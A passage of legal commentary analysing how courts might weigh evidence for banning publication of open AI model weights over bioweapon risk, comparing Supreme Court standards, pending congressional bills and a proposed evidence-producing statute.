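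Under *Brown*, the government must prove causation, and an untested summary would be weak evidence of it. The outcome under *Turner* would be closer because a sworn summary is still evidence, and the justices respected officials' judgment in *TikTok*. But public facts supported the officials in *TikTok*, while the sample statute's public record would be weakest on the point that the affidavit asserts without explanation. If the evaluator published test results that supported the affidavit, the government would probably win under *Turner*.

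This record is the closest of the four to the one in *Holder*. If the court accepted *Holder* as the standard, the government would probably win. The government's main risk would be that a judge might notice that the affidavit mixed foreign intelligence with a technical forecast, and defer only on the foreign intelligence.

### An attack traced to an open model

Suppose someone uses an open-weight model to make a pathogen that infects 40 people and kills six, and police recover the attacker's conversations with the model. This evidence would satisfy *Brown*'s requirement of an "actual problem." It would also show that someone with the model's help decided to kill, a step that no ethical experiment can test.

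If the conversations showed the attacker failing for weeks and succeeding only after the model identified a mistake, they would be strong evidence that the attacker needed the model. If they contained only questions that a textbook could answer, the government would have proved only that the attacker used it.

The company would argue that its own model had nothing to do with the crime, and that a ban on new models would leave the attacker's model in circulation. It would also propose measures aimed at whatever went wrong, such as stricter checks by the DNA supplier. The government would answer that a more capable model would help the next attacker more, and that the existing safeguards have just failed. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably accept the government's argument, but the outcome would depend heavily on the conversations. The government would have little left to prove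 under the other two standards.

All these results assume that the company's model is more capable than open models. If the model only matched GLM-5.3, the government would probably lose under *Brown* and *Turner* even after an attack, because attackers could download an equivalent model.

### A domestic developer under *Holder*

The government would do best under *Holder*, but the case fits the sample statute badly. The decision covered teaching coordinated with listed foreign groups, not independent speech. The company has no dealings with any such group. It is an American speaker addressing everyone, including millions of Americans with lawful uses for the model.

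The material support law also applies only to people who know what kind of group they are helping, whereas section 2 applies to a developer that knowingly publishes weights, even if it doesn't know who will download them. Congress could fix this by banning only the knowing transfer of weights to a designated group. Such a law would fit *Holder* well but prevent very little, since the group could still download the weights from the company's website.

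The best argument for applying *Holder* starts from its distinction between general knowledge and training in a specific skill. A model that coaches someone through laboratory work is more like training than like an essay. Posting the weights makes that coaching available to every designated group, and the company knows this even if it never speaks to one of them. The sample statute's exceptions also leave a lot of speech unrestricted, and Chief Justice Roberts gave Congress credit for similar restraint.

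This argument is strongest when the government can name a foreign group that wants such a model, because judges lack the government's intelligence about such groups. It is much weaker when the feared attacker could be anyone. A lawyer who relied on the weights being generally available would also have to explain why the same reasoning did not cover a public guide to making explosives, or even one on petitioning the United Nations.

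Suppose the chance that a court would apply *Brown* is 45 percent, *Turner* 40 percent, and *Holder* 15 percent. Combined with the confidence levels in the table, these guesses give the government about a 30 percent chance of winning with the public studies, 32 percent with the classified assessment, 62 percent with the replicated trial, and 83 percent after an attack. Other guesses would change the figures, and a foreign link would make *Holder* more likely to apply. But for a law aimed at American publishers, the replicated trial would probably help the government much more than the classified assessment.

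### What commentators say about proof

Most commentary on model weights is about whether they are speech, and much less is about how much evidence the government would need to restrict their publication. Rozenshtein's argument that weights mainly instruct machines is about whether the First Amendment covers them. If the "pure speech" essay is right, the standard in the *Brown* column would apply.

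Peter Salib and co-authors discuss both questions in the Lawfare essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They defended California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain catastrophic abilities, including help with biological weapons, or to take precautions against misuse. Salib and co-authors acknowledge that developers probably could not take adequate precautions for models with published weights, so the bill would have stopped some developers from publishing.

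Salib and co-authors think a model's weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no person writes them or can read them. They treat general AI systems as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech. They still think there are limits on how the government can regulate models, and say that courts should strike down a law against AI systems criticizing the government.

They expect a court to apply at most intermediate scrutiny, even if weights are partly expressive. They also suggest that dangerous model abilities might fall outside full protection as speech that is part of a crime or materially assists foreign terrorists. The comparison with terrorism fits *Holder* no better than the sample statute does.

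The argument Salib and co-authors make about evidence is much thinner. They call preventing a catastrophe "undoubtedly" a substantial interest, citing access to broadcast television as one of the lesser aims that the Court has accepted. But in *Turner I*, the government had that aim and still had to prove the danger. They say almost nothing about how likely an AI-assisted attack is or how a state would prove that likelihood.

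They also compare safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison supports their point that a law may incidentally limit expression. It is less helpful for deciding how much evidence a restriction needs, because officials know from long experience that fires spread in dry weather.

Under SB 1047, a developer that could not tell whether its model was dangerous could not have certified it, and so would have had to keep the weights private. The sample statute's ban applies only if the evaluator finds a danger. If a court applied *Brown*, a law that put the burden of doubt on the speaker would be much harder to defend.

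Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. That is sensible advice for a legislature that does not know what courts will decide. Protections that turn out to be unnecessary will have taken some time and money, but if the legislature omits them and weights are speech, a court may strike down the whole system just when the government needs it.

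### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. The bills cover more than published weights, but a company could challenge an order that stopped it from publishing. They differ in who would produce the evidence and what finding an order would require.

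Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In November, Jacobs had described this emergency power more narrowly in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger."

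This arrangement could give a court the best record of the three. The judge would have the government's tests of the model in dispute, a written standard to compare them with, and evaluators who could testify about both. But Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would take effect almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The Secretary might therefore issue the first orders before the standards and evaluators were in place, on a record not much better than that for the June 2026 directive.

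The meaning of "immediate" could also be disputed if the government used the word to justify blocking the publication of model weights. A developer would argue that a novice needs weeks or months of work before anyone is in danger. The government would reply that control over the weights is lost immediately on publication.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. It would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say independent verification organizations would do the testing. If the regulator refused approval, a court would then have both an outside report on the model and the regulator's reasons.

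Licensing blocks a release by default, so a model could stay off the market because the regulator was slow or uncertain, even if no one had found it dangerous. MONITOR is therefore the most exposed of the three to a prior restraint objection. Under *Brown*, the government could not defend a refusal by saying that the company had failed to prove its model safe.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill's July version better shows how a block might begin. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), every very large developer would have to hire a verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to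 refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

If the revised bill keeps that step, a judge would have a finding from someone other than the officials who issued the order, which would be useful because officials and companies both have reasons to slant the evidence. The July version also prohibited material misrepresentations in the verifiers' reports. But the verifiers would mainly assess whether a company's safety practices reduced catastrophic risk enough, rather than test how much one model would help a novice. Without a binding standard, the judge would also have trouble deciding how much risk was too much.

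Much would depend on rules that officials have not yet written. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide what a verifier's assessment must contain and how to prevent conflicts of interest. The rules might be good enough to require controlled comparisons and published margins of error, or weak enough to accept a checklist.

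None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, so courts might also have to review a state's ban. A state would have a weaker claim than Congress to deference on national security, as California's defeat in *Brown* suggests.

Two other drafts are less specific about how much evidence would be required. The Senate negotiators' bill would impose a duty of care on developers, but Stan reports that the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government and disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That threshold sets how severe the harm must be, but a court would still need to know how likely it was. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its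 ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Writing a law that produces evidence

Congress could improve its chances by making the government collect good evidence before it blocks anything. A stronger version of section 2 might read:

> **(a) Finding.** The evaluator may forbid publication of a model's weights only after testing the model and finding that a novice with access to it would be substantially more able to produce a pandemic pathogen than a novice with only the internet and every model already public. **(b) Methods.** The evaluator shall publish its methods and results, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. **(c) Expiry.** A ban ends after six months unless the evaluator repeats the tests and reaches the same finding. **(d) Review.** Within 14 days of a finding, the government shall ask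 a federal court to confirm it, and shall bear the burden of proof. The court shall rule within 60 days.

A finding about the specific model answers the complaint that the government is relying on old studies of other models. Adding existing models to the comparison removes the most obvious tailoring problem, because the evaluator could no longer ban a model that added nothing to the risk from existing ones. But many releases might each add too little risk to be banned and together add a lot. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the evaluator to compare each new model with those available on a fixed earlier date, but then the ban would sometimes cover models whose publication no longer mattered.

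The evaluator could not run a full laboratory trial for every model, since Active Site's trial took about eight months from its start to publication. More practically, it could run a large trial every year and use it to check which quick tests predict laboratory success. A judge would then have a reason to trust the quick tests, which is missing from today's record.

Published methods would let the company and outside scientists find mistakes. The current federal system shows the problem with secrecy. In October, the Trump administration had still not released the framework it was using to review models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that this left it unclear even which models the framework covered. An evaluator could publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the scoring rules without publishing the dangerous tasks. It should also define "substantially"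 in advance, for example by requiring that the model at least double the success rate. Otherwise a company could fairly suspect that the evaluator had chosen the threshold after seeing the results.

An expiry date makes sense because a rival might publish an equivalent model within six months, and the ban would then prevent little. The date also forces the government to use newer research. But if the evaluator missed a deadline by a week, the company could publish weights that nobody could take back, so a court should be able to extend the ban briefly while the tests finish.

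The model for prompt review is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a film exhibitor who had shown a movie without submitting it to state censors. The Court held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, must go to court quickly or let the film run, and may block it only briefly before a judge decides. The Court has since excused content-neutral permit rules from some of these safeguards, and the government might claim the same exemption for restrictions on weights. Congress would still be wiser to include the safeguards.

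Sixty days is a short time to resolve a scientific dispute, but a judge who had the evaluator's full results could at least decide whether they supported the finding. The weights would stay private in the meantime, so the court could hear the company without risking an irreversible release. If the government relied on intelligence, Congress could let the company's lawyers obtain security clearances and challenge it in a closed hearing. People outside the hearing still could not judge that part of the case, which is a good reason to keep the evidence about the model itself public.
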